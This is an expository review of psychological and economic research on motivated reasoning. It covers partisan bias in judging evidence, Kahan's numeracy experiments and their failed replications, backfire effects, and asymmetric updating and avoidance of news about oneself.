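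Celniker's answer is that his questions were about particular features of the method. Finding out that murder rates were lower in eight pairs of states may give a sceptic reason to think that something has gone wrong, but not that ten pairs is a smaller sample than she thought, or that murder rates are a worse measure of violent crime. This is a good answer, but people's ratings on all eight questions were so similar that they may mostly have reflected a general impression. Two of the questions, on whether the data were helpful and how valid the results would be, also prompt people to consider whether the result is likely to be true. Someone who has good reason to think poorly of a study overall, and then marks it down on every question, is being careless but isn't necessarily protecting a belief.

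Celniker also tried to separate what people wanted from what they expected. He asked them beforehand whether they supported the death penalty and whether they thought it worked. In the third experiment, each answer helped to predict how biased people were, even after he controlled for the other. In the first, a smaller study on the same subject, only the belief that the death penalty worked predicted bias. In the second, which concerned research showing that trigger warnings don't reduce anxiety, only support for the warnings did, and the bias was much smaller. From all four experiments, Celniker and Ditto conclude that preferences and prior beliefs each bias people's judgements independently.

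The effect of preferences is the better evidence for a motive, but it is hard to separate from the effect of expectations. In the third experiment, support for the death penalty and belief were closely related (a correlation of 0.76), and Celniker measured each with a single question. One question can't capture everything a person expects about the death penalty, and their support will partly reflect the expectations it missed. Support could then seem to have an effect of its own even if only expectations mattered. Celniker also asked people how they were feeling just before they rated the study. Their feelings explained at most about 6% of the effect of knowing the result, so if their wishes affected their ratings, it was not mainly through feelings they could report.

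The first three experiments used only results that liberals tend to dislike, so they can't show whether conservatives do the same thing. The fourth used versions friendly to each side.

Rating the method first made people somewhat more open to an unwelcome result. In the third experiment, sceptics found the study more credible if they had committed to an opinion of its method before learning the result. But in the first experiment, sceptics who rated the method first did not change their minds about the death penalty significantly more than those who knew the result from the start.

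### Considering the opposite

People can do something similar in their heads. In 1984, Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment and found that asking people how they would have rated a study with the opposite result made them fairer, while telling them to be objective did not.

The contrast suggests that the students weren't being unfair on purpose. A reminder to be objective doesn't help people who think they already are, but a specific question may lead them to notice something they had missed. This fits Kunda's view that wanting to be right helps only people who have a better way of reasoning available. The contrast doesn't show that a wish caused the one-sidedness, since the question could also correct someone who had let her expectations affect her view of a study's method.

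Rating the studies evenly isn't always an improvement, either. The reader who thinks deterrence 80% likely could say, after careful thought, that she would have trusted the study less if it had found the opposite, because that result is less likely to be true. She would be right about how far to trust the study, but her judgement of whether ten pairs of states is enough shouldn't depend on the result.

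### Giving people a wish

Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that only experiments that change what people want can show whether one-sided judgements of evidence come from a motive, and that nobody has yet done this cleanly for politics. Thaler and Celniker inferred people's wishes from their party or their opinions, which come with expectations formed over a lifetime.

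Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, offer a partial solution based on the order in which people learn things. Someone who follows Bayes' rule reaches the same conclusion whichever of two facts she learns first. But if one fact makes a person want a particular conclusion, as learning which party endorses a proposal might, it can affect how she reads the other only if she learns it first. In their first experiment, they randomly varied the party behind real endorsements of ballot proposals and when people learned of the endorsements. But order also matters to people who don't care about the answer. In Tetlock's murder trial study, participants gave too much weight to whatever evidence they heard first, so researchers have to show that order matters more when the first fact is political.

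Outside politics, experimenters have assigned wishes at random. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong told some students that extraverts succeed and others that introverts do. The two groups must have been about equally outgoing to begin with, and only the first had a reason to want to be extraverts. Even this design leaves room for an explanation other than motive, because a student who already expects to succeed, and learns that extraverts usually do, has been given some evidence that she is one.

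## Party loyalty, numerical skill and corrections

Researchers can make some students wish they were extraverts, but they can't assign people a party loyalty, so in politics they mostly compare people who already support different parties. This work produced the striking claim that people who are good with numbers are the most biased, because they use their skill to defend their side. A later study twice the size of the original did not confirm it. There is even less support for the claim that correcting a falsehood makes people believe it more strongly. But people do interpret the same figures somewhat differently depending on whether the figures suit their party.

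### Why a wrong belief can be cheap

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks people reason about divisive subjects in a way that keeps them in good standing with their group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues call this identity-protective cognition in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017).

Suppose a man in a conservative farming town comes to think that climate change is a serious danger. His opinion will have no noticeable effect on the climate, because one person's vote and shopping are too small to matter. But if his neighbours see that opinion as a sign of which side he is on, he may lose friends, and perhaps customers. A climate sceptic in a liberal university department runs the same risk. Each of them is personally better off sharing the group's view, whether or not it is true. The harm comes when millions of people do this, because they all have to live with the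 resulting policies.

Kahan and colleagues think that few facts become signs of loyalty to a group. Republicans and Democrats agree that antibiotics work against bacterial infections, and people's views on the health risks of mobile phones rarely damage their friendships.

One difficulty for the theory is that the man's standing depends on what he says, not on what he privately thinks, so he could protect it by keeping quiet or lying. Kahan and colleagues also tested the theory with an online survey, where no neighbour would see the answers, and they didn't measure what anyone stood to lose. The theory can explain their results only if social pressure had shaped people's habits of thought long before the survey.

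### The skin-cream problem

In spring 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a short problem. Some read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes, with these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without the percentages, and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. The correct answer was that they were more likely to get worse, because 223 of the 298 people who used the cream got better (75%), compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't (84%). The cream can seem to work because 223 is much bigger than both 75 and 107, but more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it.

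Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream worked. The rest read about cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. The ban looks harmful at first, but crime rose in 75% of the cities that had one and 84% of those that didn't, so cities with a ban did better. As with the cream, swapping the headings reversed the correct answer, and in all four versions the answer that seems right at first is wrong.

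Everyone also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. On the skin cream problem, people with high numeracy scores did much better than the rest, and politics made no difference. Among the top tenth in numeracy, 75% solved the skin cream problem, but only 57% solved the gun problem.

The next table shows how much numeracy helped with the gun problem. It uses the researchers' statistical model to compare people who got seven answers right on the numeracy test with people who got three right. The figures are in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

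| | Correct answer suits their party | Correct answer doesn't suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 more likely to be right (±20) | 11 more likely (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 more likely to be right (±16) | 3 more likely (±16) |

Numeracy mainly helped people whose side the correct answer favoured. As a result, the gap between them and people whose side it didn't favour was 25 points at low numeracy and 45 at high numeracy.

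Kahan and colleagues explain this by arguing that people stop thinking once the figures seem to support their side. A Democrat who glances at the figures and thinks they show that the ban cut crime will stop there, however good she is at arithmetic. If they seem to show that the ban raised crime, she looks again, but she will find the mistake only if she is good with numbers. Erica Dawson, one of Kahan's co-authors, had found something similar with Wason's card problem, which people solved more often when they disliked the rule. People weren't simply ticking their party's answer without looking at the figures, because then the less numerate would have done as well as the numerate whenever that answer was right.

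The evidence that skill widens the gap is weaker than the 45-point figure makes it look. The increase from 25 to 45 points has a margin of error of 16 points. Only about a tenth of participants, roughly 28 for each version of the problem, got seven or more numeracy questions right.

Another result suggests that party loyalty was not the only influence on people's answers. People of average politics did 26 points better on the gun problem when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban to fail. If so, that expectation affected answers about as much as party did for less numerate people. A surprising result can make people recheck the figures even when they have no preference about the answer.

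### Whether skill widens the gap

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four early attempts to repeat the study that supported it. Kahan and Peters ran one themselves, with 1,596 people, and another used figures about climate change with 504 Australians.

Connor and colleagues then gave 746 people, mostly British, figures on whether a stricter entry policy made immigrants more or less radical. People's politics affected their answers, but no more among the numerate than among the rest. This was weak evidence against Kahan's finding, because the researchers ran out of money before reaching their planned 1,600 participants. They also had everyone research the subject for ten minutes first, which might have changed how people approached the problem.

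Other teams also failed to find that numeracy widened the gap. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people's politics biased their answers, but not that more numerate people were more biased. They had only 55 participants, nearly all liberal. Emil Persson and colleagues ran a large preregistered replication in 2021 and did not reproduce the original result either. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), 1,114 Americans read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, although the parties disagreed sharply over these subjects.

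Kahan and Peters replied that many of the failures came from small, easily recruited samples, and that a proper test needed a sample representative of Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran such a test in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They first checked with one of the original researchers that their sample would be good enough, then tested 2,355 people. Each person saw the original four numbers, relabelled as the results of a policy on guns, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

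More numerate people did better whichever answer was correct. The same rise in numeracy added 11.1 percentage points to a person's chance of being right when the answer suited their party and 11.0 when it didn't. On gun control, the subject Kahan studied, people did better when the correct answer suited their party, by 19 points in the lower half of the numeracy scores but only 2 in the upper half. This difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that skilled reasoners diverge most.

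People were still 9.3 points more likely overall to solve the problem when the answer suited their side, and 8.1 points more likely after Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what people already believed about the policy. The question was only about what the table showed, so beliefs about guns or taxes should have been irrelevant. But people are more likely to judge an argument valid if they agree with its conclusion, even on subjects they don't care about. *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) gives the example of arguments that end with "Roses are living things". So part of the 9.3-point gap might come from belief rather than party loyalty, and one survey question about belief can't remove all of that part.

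### Left and right

Psychologists have long argued about whether conservatives are more biased than liberals. In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants. In each, liberals and conservatives judged information that was nearly identical except for which side it favoured. The average correlation between people's judgements and whether the information suited them was 0.245, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.5. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a negligible difference.

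Baron and Jost raised the familiar objection that prior beliefs could explain these results. Ditto (2019) replies in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the team had tried to avoid this problem. They excluded experiments that measured only people's opinions on an issue afterwards, and kept those in which people judged the information itself, such as the quality of a study. Ditto accepts that a person's final opinion should depend on her prior beliefs, but thinks her view of the evidence should also rest on independent standards. Otherwise she would accept everything that agreed with her and could never learn that she was wrong.

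That would be a serious fault, but the experiments don't show that people have it. They show that people give some weight to whether a result fits what they already believe, as a reader with no preference about the answer also would. Ditto also reports that ordinary people, when asked about results like these, agree that the results show bias. Their agreement is evidence of how people use the word "bias", but it doesn't establish what caused the results.

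Baron and Jost also argued that researchers had picked subjects on which both sides were likely to be equally biased. Ditto replies that most of the 51 experiments weren't designed to compare the two sides, and that they covered issues including abortion, gun control, immigration and tax. The reply is reasonable for the experiments themselves, but two groups that are equally biased on matched tasks may still differ in how often they encounter misleading information in daily life. Ditto agrees that the meta-analysis doesn't settle the wider question.

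### Corrections that were supposed to backfire

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false belief could strengthen it, which became known as the backfire effect. They had students read a news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. For some students, the story added that inspectors had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction thought Iraq had such weapons before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction.

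Only 33 conservatives took part in that comparison, so a gap of this size is barely distinguishable from chance. In a second experiment, the correction about weapons no longer backfired among conservatives in general, but a correction about the effect of Bush's tax cuts did backfire.

*Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* sets out a common explanation of why people might resist corrections. Political opinions come with strong feelings, which automatically make people want to defend those opinions. If this fully explained their resistance, helping people manage their feelings should make them more open to fact-checks. Petrova (2026), in *Why voters reject opposing facts*, describes a study in which it did not.

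Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. In 2019 they reported five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 claims, many on the most divisive subjects in American politics. No correction backfired, and on average corrections made people's beliefs more accurate. Nyhan has since written that the effect is rare, and that the bigger problem is how soon the benefits of a correction fade.

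Guess and Coppock also found no backfire in three experiments with evidence about policies. In the one on the death penalty, supporters and opponents shifted their views in parallel.

Parallel movement rules out backfire but not bias. The smoker who underrated the evidence from her scan still became more worried, but she put her risk at 27% instead of 43%. Someone who dislikes a study's result could underrate it in the same way, and an experiment that records only the direction of change would not detect this. Detecting it requires knowing how far people should have moved, which nobody knows for most political evidence.

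### Paying for the right answer

Supporters of different parties often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may not all believe what they say. Someone can show support for her party by giving the answer that flatters it, since her answer to a survey has no consequences for her.

In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues tested this by paying some people small sums for correct answers. Payment cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When they also paid a smaller sum for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%. Markus Prior and colleagues found a similar drop that year with questions about the economy.

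Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks found that some people will even give an answer they can see is false. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, they showed Americans photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which had more people. Obama's crowd was obviously bigger, but 15% of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters.

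Payment could also shrink the gap even if people's unpaid answers were sincere. It gives them an accuracy goal, so they may think harder and remember something inconvenient. Or they may think the official figures are wrong but give the official answer to get the money. The results for "don't know" also suggest that many people have no real belief on the question and choose the answer that suits their party because they know of nothing that contradicts it, in which case they are neither lying nor defending a cherished belief.

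The timing of the offer can help to separate these possibilities. In *Effect of Incentives on Motivated Numeracy Amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina note that Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood had earlier told people about the payment only after showing them a numerical problem like Kahan's. That tests whether people misreport what they have learned. Chung and colleagues announced the payment beforehand, which tests whether people read the figures differently in the first place.

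Paying participants doesn't remove the gap entirely. Thaler's participants could earn a bonus and still trusted messages more when they suited their party. Surveys without payment exaggerate how much party supporters disagree about facts, but some of the disagreement is sincere.

### Party supporters as press secretaries

Party supporters can sincerely disagree without motivated reasoning. They read different news and trust different people, and someone who hears mostly one side's facts can form biased beliefs while trying hard to be right. Daniel Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, accepts that most experiments can't rule this out, but he still thinks motivated reasoning is the better explanation.

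Williams argues that people who identify with a party treat it as a team and want it to win. In his view, this makes them want to argue for it, which in turn changes what they believe. He compares party supporters to press secretaries, who rarely invent facts but choose and interpret them to make their employer look good. This motive differs from that of Kahan's farmer, who is protecting his place in the group rather than trying to help it win.

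The idea explains why people sometimes favour beliefs that upset them. A voter whose party is out of power may be quick to believe that crime is rising, even though she doesn't want more crime, because it is a good argument against the government. The idea also accounts for how often people accept an awkward fact and then explain it away. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans came to agree on how many American soldiers had died but disagreed about whether the number was high. *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan-Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) reports four experiments in different countries. Party supporters correctly changed their view of the economy when they saw new facts, and then credited their own side or blamed the other.

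Williams has two further arguments against the view that trust and information alone explain partisan favouritism. He asks why people who care only about the truth would rely on openly biased news sources. He also notes that football fans and ethnic groups in conflict favour their own side in the same way, so it would be odd if this favouritism had a completely different cause in politics.

The argument about news sources is weaker than it looks, since a source rarely seems biased to people who agree with it. The argument about blame has a similar problem, because someone who already thinks their party manages the economy well has some reason to look elsewhere for the cause of a recession. The comparison with football is better, because fans of both teams watch the same match.

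Little and Nunnari unintentionally tested a central part of Williams's account. In their first experiment, party endorsements of ballot proposals influenced how people said they would vote more than twice as much as a favourable argument did. But it made no difference whether people learned of the endorsement before or after the arguments, so the endorsement apparently didn't make them want a conclusion and read the arguments differently as a result. People also didn't remember the arguments that suited their party any better.

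In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out political parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, the share who intended to vote for the proposal was about 7 percentage points higher in the group that had to defend it than in the group that had to oppose it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 points. Knowing their side in advance apparently changed how people took in the information.

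These results support Williams's claim that arguing for something biases belief, but not his claim that party loyalty makes people argue automatically. He could reply that Little and Nunnari chose proposals with supporters and opponents in both parties, so party members had little reason to defend them. The bias might well appear on abortion or immigration. It might also be strongest among politicians and activists, who spend more time arguing than most voters.

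Williams's theory also risks fitting almost any result. Party supporters who resist the evidence can be described as defending their side, and those who accept it as staying believable, as a good press secretary must. Williams himself notes that people sometimes avoid hearing the other side's arguments, which fits the theory badly because an advocate ought to want to know what the opponents will say.

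### When the evidence is on video

A political scandal lets researchers see how party supporters respond to unwelcome news outside an experiment. Britain's "Partygate" scandal was over gatherings in government buildings while Covid rules banned other people from meeting. A related video came out while a nationally representative survey was under way. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used this timing to study how the video affected people's views of the government.

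After the video, the governing party's supporters thought less of the government's handling of Covid, liked the party less and were less likely to say they would vote for it. People who supported no party reacted in the same way. Opposition supporters' views hardly changed, probably because their opinion of the government was already so low. Onishi argues that party supporters have little room for motivated reasoning when the evidence of serious misconduct is clear and there is no doubt about who is responsible.

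The study avoids some problems of laboratory experiments, since the video was real and nobody had to be told to read about it. But other events in the same few days could also have affected the answers. The results also don't show that government supporters were unbiased. Their views moved toward the evidence, as people's views do in correction experiments, but might have moved further if the culprits had belonged to another party.

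Voters are sometimes reluctant to blame their own side. In a survey of more than 6,000 adults about the pandemic, supporters of the governing party saw its results more favourably, held it less responsible for bad ones and remembered its performance differently (Nuffield Politics Research Centre, *Government Performance*, 2024). Voters also put more mental effort into defending a convicted politician from their own party and into finding fault with one from the other party, according to research reported in *Donald Trump and Hunter Biden convictions shed light on the mental gymnastics* (Dolan, 2026).

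A voter can watch a video of misconduct for herself, but if she hasn't followed a trial, she has to trust the prosecutors, the court and the journalists who report it. If she thinks they are against her party, she has a reason other than her own wishes to doubt the verdict. To find out whether this difference matters, researchers would have to show party supporters the same misconduct both as a verdict and on video.

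## Learning good and bad news about oneself

Economists have given people news about their own intelligence and told them how reliable it is. Bayes' rule then determines what each person should believe, a standard that researchers rarely have for political evidence. Some of these experiments found asymmetric updating, in which people give good news more weight than equally strong bad news. Others found no difference, or the opposite. There is also evidence that people forget unwelcome feedback within weeks, and that a few would pay not to hear it.

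### Signals of known accuracy

Asking people how good they are does not show whether they flatter themselves. In a 1981 survey, 88% of the American drivers asked thought they were safer than the median driver. But suppose half of all drivers are safe and never have accidents, and half of the unsafe ones have had an accident. Three drivers in four then have a clean record, and each can correctly conclude that she has a 67% chance of being in the safer half. Most drivers would then think they were probably safer than the median driver without flattering themselves. The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra have made an argument of this kind.

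*Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) tracked people's beliefs as they received news about themselves. Students took a four-minute online IQ quiz and then estimated the probability that they had scored in the top half. A computer reported "Top" or "Bottom" four times, and the students gave a new estimate after each report. The researchers told them that each report came from one of two robots, picked at random. Wise Bob always told the truth and Joke Bob answered at random, so a report was right 75% of the time.

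The researchers designed the payment so that a student did best by reporting what she believed, whether or not she liked taking risks. Each student stated the probability that she had scored in the top half, and the computer drew a random number from 0 to 100. If its number was higher than hers, she got that percentage chance of winning $3. Otherwise, she won $3 if she had scored in the top half. Suppose she thinks her chance is 60% but says 80%. If the computer draws 70, her prize depends on her quiz score, which she thinks gives her a 60% chance of winning, when an honest answer would have given her 70%.

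Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum, and researchers add a weight to measure how much of the news a person uses:

log of new odds = log of old odds + weight × log of likelihood ratio

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a weight of 1 for all news. Researchers estimate one weight for good news and another for bad.

Take a student who starts at 0.50, so that the log of her odds is 0. Students in the top half are three times as likely as the others to get a "Top" report, so its likelihood ratio is 3, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. For a "Bottom" report the logarithm is −1.10. If she follows Bayes' rule and gets one report of each kind, she ends up back at 0.50. If instead she has a weight of 0.8 for good news and 0.5 for bad:

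- The good report takes her to 0.8 × 1.10 = 0.88, a probability of 0.71.
- The bad report then takes her to 0.88 − 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.33, a probability of 0.58.

The two reports cancel out, but she has become more confident.

If she was in the bottom half, she would still find out eventually with these weights. She would get about three bad reports for every good one, and together the three would lower her log odds by more than the good one raised them. But she would learn the truth only about a third as fast as she should. To stay deluded, she would need to give good news at least three times the weight of bad news.

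### Experiments that disagree

Mobius and colleagues mainly analysed the 656 of 1,058 students who changed their belief at least once and never in the wrong direction. Their average weights were 0.37 for good news and 0.30 for bad. A student who started at 50% would therefore move to 60% after a good report and 42% after a bad one, when she should move to 75% and 25%. The students learned too little from both kinds of report, and slightly less from the bad ones. The 224 students who got two good and two bad reports also favoured the good news, ending up 4.8 percentage points more confident on average when their beliefs should not have changed.

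Mobius and colleagues explain both patterns by supposing that people enjoy thinking they are clever but also have decisions to make. If a weak student discounted only bad news, a few lucky reports could make her very confident, and she might choose a career that doesn't suit her. Reacting weakly to all news reduces this danger. The 2022 published version of *Managing Self-Confidence* adds that changes in people's confidence affected whether they chose to enter a competition, and that the more biased people did not correct for their bias.

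Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback on their intelligence and looks. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news their beliefs were much less predictable and took little account of how strong the news was. When the feedback was about something neutral, its direction made no difference.

Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, tested whether this kind of pattern occurs only when people want something to be true. He had 326 participants at New York University judge the chances of four events. Two were that they had scored in the top 15% on a quiz and that they had guessed the temperature on a past day to within five degrees. The other two depended on dice rolls. For each event, half of the participants stood to win an extra $80 if it had happened. Participants received reports about whether the events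 had happened from three "gremlins", two who always told the truth and one who always lied.

The table compares his results with those of Mobius and colleagues, who also invited some students back a month later to judge a robot's score instead of their own. Where people had no stake in the result, "good news" means a report that the robot was in the top half or that the event had happened.

| | Weight on good news | Weight on bad news |
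|---|---|---|
| Mobius and colleagues, own score | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Mobius and colleagues, own score, students who came back | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Mobius and colleagues, robot's score, the same students | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Coutts, pride or money at stake | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Coutts, nothing at stake | 0.58 | 0.81 |

Coutts's participants gave bad news more weight than good news, but they did the same when they had no reason to care, so something other than their wishes must have caused the difference. Because the events were unlikely, 63% of the reports were negative, meaning that the event hadn't happened. Coutts found that people reacted more strongly to a negative report if they had already received several.

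He also shows that a single comparison can mislead. People were about as asymmetric when they judged their own quiz score as when they judged dice. They were more asymmetric than people judging someone else's score, and that comparison alone would look like evidence of wounded pride.

Mobius and colleagues relied on a single comparison, with the robot, which only partly supports them. The students gave reports about the robot roughly twice as much weight as reports about themselves, so something about judging themselves did make them learn less. But the gap between the weights they gave good and bad news was about 0.10 in both cases. This comparison used data from only about 20 students. When Mobius and colleagues included all the returning students who had seen the same reports both times, about 60 people, the gap was larger for the robot (0.16) than for the students themselves (0.09).

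A financial stake alone does not seem to produce the bias either. Coutts describes an experiment by the economist Kai Barron in which people judged which of two urns some coloured balls came from, and stood to earn more if it was one urn rather than the other. They gave good news no extra weight.

### When the truth will come out

Drobner (2020), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, lists eight economics experiments on how people respond to news about themselves. Two found that people gave more weight to good news, two found that they gave more weight to bad news, three found no difference, and one found a difference only after some time had passed. Drobner suspected that it matters whether people expect to find out the truth, since thinking oneself clever brings little pleasure if the real score is about to be revealed.

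In an experiment in Munich, 200 people solved puzzles and estimated their chances of coming first, second, third or fourth in a group of four. The experimenter then told half of them that they would learn their rank at the end of the session, and the other half that they never would. Everyone then found out whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group, and estimated their chances again.

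Among people who would never learn their rank, those who got good news moved their estimate by 0.67 of a place for each additional place that Bayes' rule required. Those who got bad news lowered their estimate by about a third of a place no matter how far they should have moved it, and their corresponding figure was only 0.08. Among people who were about to learn their rank, the figures were 0.53 for good news and 0.65 for bad, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

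The result is less clear than these figures suggest. Only 50 people got each kind of news in each group, and the difference in how the two groups responded to bad news was not quite significant. Even people who would never learn their rank did not end up significantly more optimistic, on average, than Bayes' rule implied. Batmanov and Grigoryeva reran Drobner's analysis, found no coding errors and reproduced all his findings, but they used the same data, so their check cannot show whether new participants would behave the same way.

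Drobner also asked people how much the puzzles mattered for success at university and at work. Among those who would never learn their rank, people who had received good news thought the puzzles mattered more than people who had received bad news did, even after he controlled for their scores and earlier beliefs. This resembles Festinger's example of a smoker who decides that a long life is overrated.

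In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2025), participants who knew they would learn their true rank in four weeks gave unfavourable reports less weight than favourable ones. Perhaps expecting to learn the truth limits this bias only when people will learn it soon. Similarly, Kevin Taylor and James Shepperd found in 1998 that people became more pessimistic about having a serious medical condition if they expected the test result soon.

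Researchers can test for a motive more directly by changing how much people care. In *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization*, the experimenters influenced how relevant people thought an IQ test was to their self-image. People who thought it more relevant updated more optimistically. This is better evidence of a motive than a comparison with dice or robots, because everyone was judging the same thing.

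### Estimating one's chances of illness and crime

Psychologists have mostly studied beliefs about the future. In 1980 Neil Weinstein reported that students thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer various misfortunes, a pattern he called unrealistic optimism. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that accurate answers can produce this pattern. Suppose 20 people in 100 carry a gene that gives them a 40% risk of a disease, and the other 80 have a risk of 2.5%. The average risk is 10%, so the 80 would be right to say that their risk is below average.

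In 2011 Tali Sharot and her colleagues asked people how likely they were to experience events such as being robbed or getting Alzheimer's disease, told them the average risk for someone like them, and asked again. People changed their estimates more after good news, when the average was lower than they had said, than after bad news, when it was higher. Activity in frontal areas of the brain also followed bad news less closely than good news. Drobner lists 15 studies of this kind, 14 of which found that people respond more to good news, a pattern called optimistic updating.

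The exception was a 2016 paper in which Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and others argued that the result was a statistical artefact. One problem is how researchers decide what counts as bad news. Suppose a woman who has never smoked thinks the average risk of lung cancer is 10% and hers is 4%, then learns that the average is 7%. Because 7% is higher than 4%, researchers count this as bad news and expect her estimate to rise. But the average is lower than she thought, so she should lower her estimate to about 3%. When she does, she seems to be ignoring bad news. Anyone who thinks their risk is below average, as many people do, can be misclassified in this way.

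Shah and colleagues simulated people who followed Bayes' rule perfectly, and the usual analysis made them look optimistic. They then ran five experiments, analysed the results in several ways, and found no optimistic updating. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that they still found the bias in three new tests. Joseph Marks and Stephanie Baines reported that year that it appeared for pleasant events as well as unpleasant ones.

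*Optimism where there is none* reports three preregistered versions of the experiment, in which 300 people took part, with events that were neither good nor bad. The methods of earlier studies still produced asymmetric updating. People may still be biased about cancer, but the usual analysis can't show this if it gives similar results for events that nobody hopes for or fears. Researchers would need to show that the asymmetry is larger for events people care about.

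In a doctoral thesis, Razi gave people information they knew to be false. It should not have affected their estimates of future misfortunes, so there is less room for argument about how much those estimates should have changed. People still changed them, and by more when the false news was good. Estimates are easily pulled towards any number people have just seen. That alone would not explain why good news had a larger effect, but the way researchers sort good news from bad could.

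### Forgetting bad feedback

In an experiment published in 2020 by the economist Florian Zimmermann, people took an intelligence test and learned how they had done compared with some of the other participants. Those who estimated their rank straight afterwards took good and bad feedback into account about equally. Among those who gave their estimate a month later, good feedback still affected beliefs, but bad feedback had lost most of its influence. People were also worse at remembering bad feedback than good feedback.

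The bias weakened when Zimmermann offered people more money for accuracy. Since a reward could bring the memories back, people can't have lost them completely. It seems more likely that they hadn't tried very hard to remember.

Someone with no wish to be clever might show the same pattern. Most people expect to do fairly well on a test, and a bad result may be harder to remember because it doesn't fit that expectation. A reward would make them search their memory harder in that case too. The 2025 experiment by Cordes and colleagues helps a little, because they found motivated memory among the participants who thought the task measured something about them. But those participants may also have had stronger expectations of doing well.

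Memory can also make people's prospects look better than they are. In a four-week experiment reported in *Motivated Procrastination* (2024), participants had to finish a tedious task without knowing how long it was. Those with more room for wishful thinking became too optimistic about the work ahead and put more of it off. The researchers traced this optimism to what participants remembered.

If the effect of bad news mostly fades over weeks, experiments that last an hour will often miss the bias. This might explain some of the disagreement among the economists, but not why some of them found a bias within an hour.

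### Not wanting to know

People can also protect a belief by avoiding information about it. At the end of their experiment, Mobius and colleagues asked the students how much they would pay for $2 and how much for $2 plus a private email saying whether they had scored in the top half. About 9% offered less when the email was included, so they would have paid to avoid knowing. On average, students would have paid 17 cents to find out and 52 cents to stop the other participants from seeing the result.

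Less confident students were more likely to avoid the information. The researchers had randomly assigned quiz versions of very different difficulty, and the harder versions lowered students' confidence whatever their ability. This allowed the researchers to show that low confidence caused students to avoid the information. Eil and Rao likewise found that people who had received negative feedback were averse to learning more.

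In an experiment reported in *Protecting the Ego* (Castagnetti and Schmacker, 2020), people could choose what kind of feedback they got about their IQ rank. They tended to choose kinds that made bad news less noticeable, and then reacted less to it. They did not do this when the feedback was about a random number.

The best-known medical example is Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited condition. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can detect it long before symptoms appear. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported in 2013 that few people at risk take the test. Refusing it can be reasonable, since there is no cure and the result may be devastating. But the untested people also expressed optimism about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease. Someone who believed the chance was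 50% would plan for both possibilities.

In other cases people avoid medical news only weakly. In a study published in 2008, Rebecca Thornton offered people in rural Malawi free HIV tests and randomly varied how much she would pay them to collect the result. Without payment, 34% collected it, and even the smallest payment doubled that share. The walk to the clinic may have deterred many of those who stayed away as much as fear did.

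Investors also seem to avoid financial news. Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi found in 2009 that investors looked at their portfolios more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling, a pattern called the ostrich effect. A later study of online investment accounts found that logins dropped by 9.5% after the market fell. But an investor who has heard that the market fell already knows roughly what she has lost. If she doesn't plan to sell, seeing the exact figure would only upset her, and she may be avoiding it to spare her feelings without believing anything false.

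## Finding excuses for self-interested conduct

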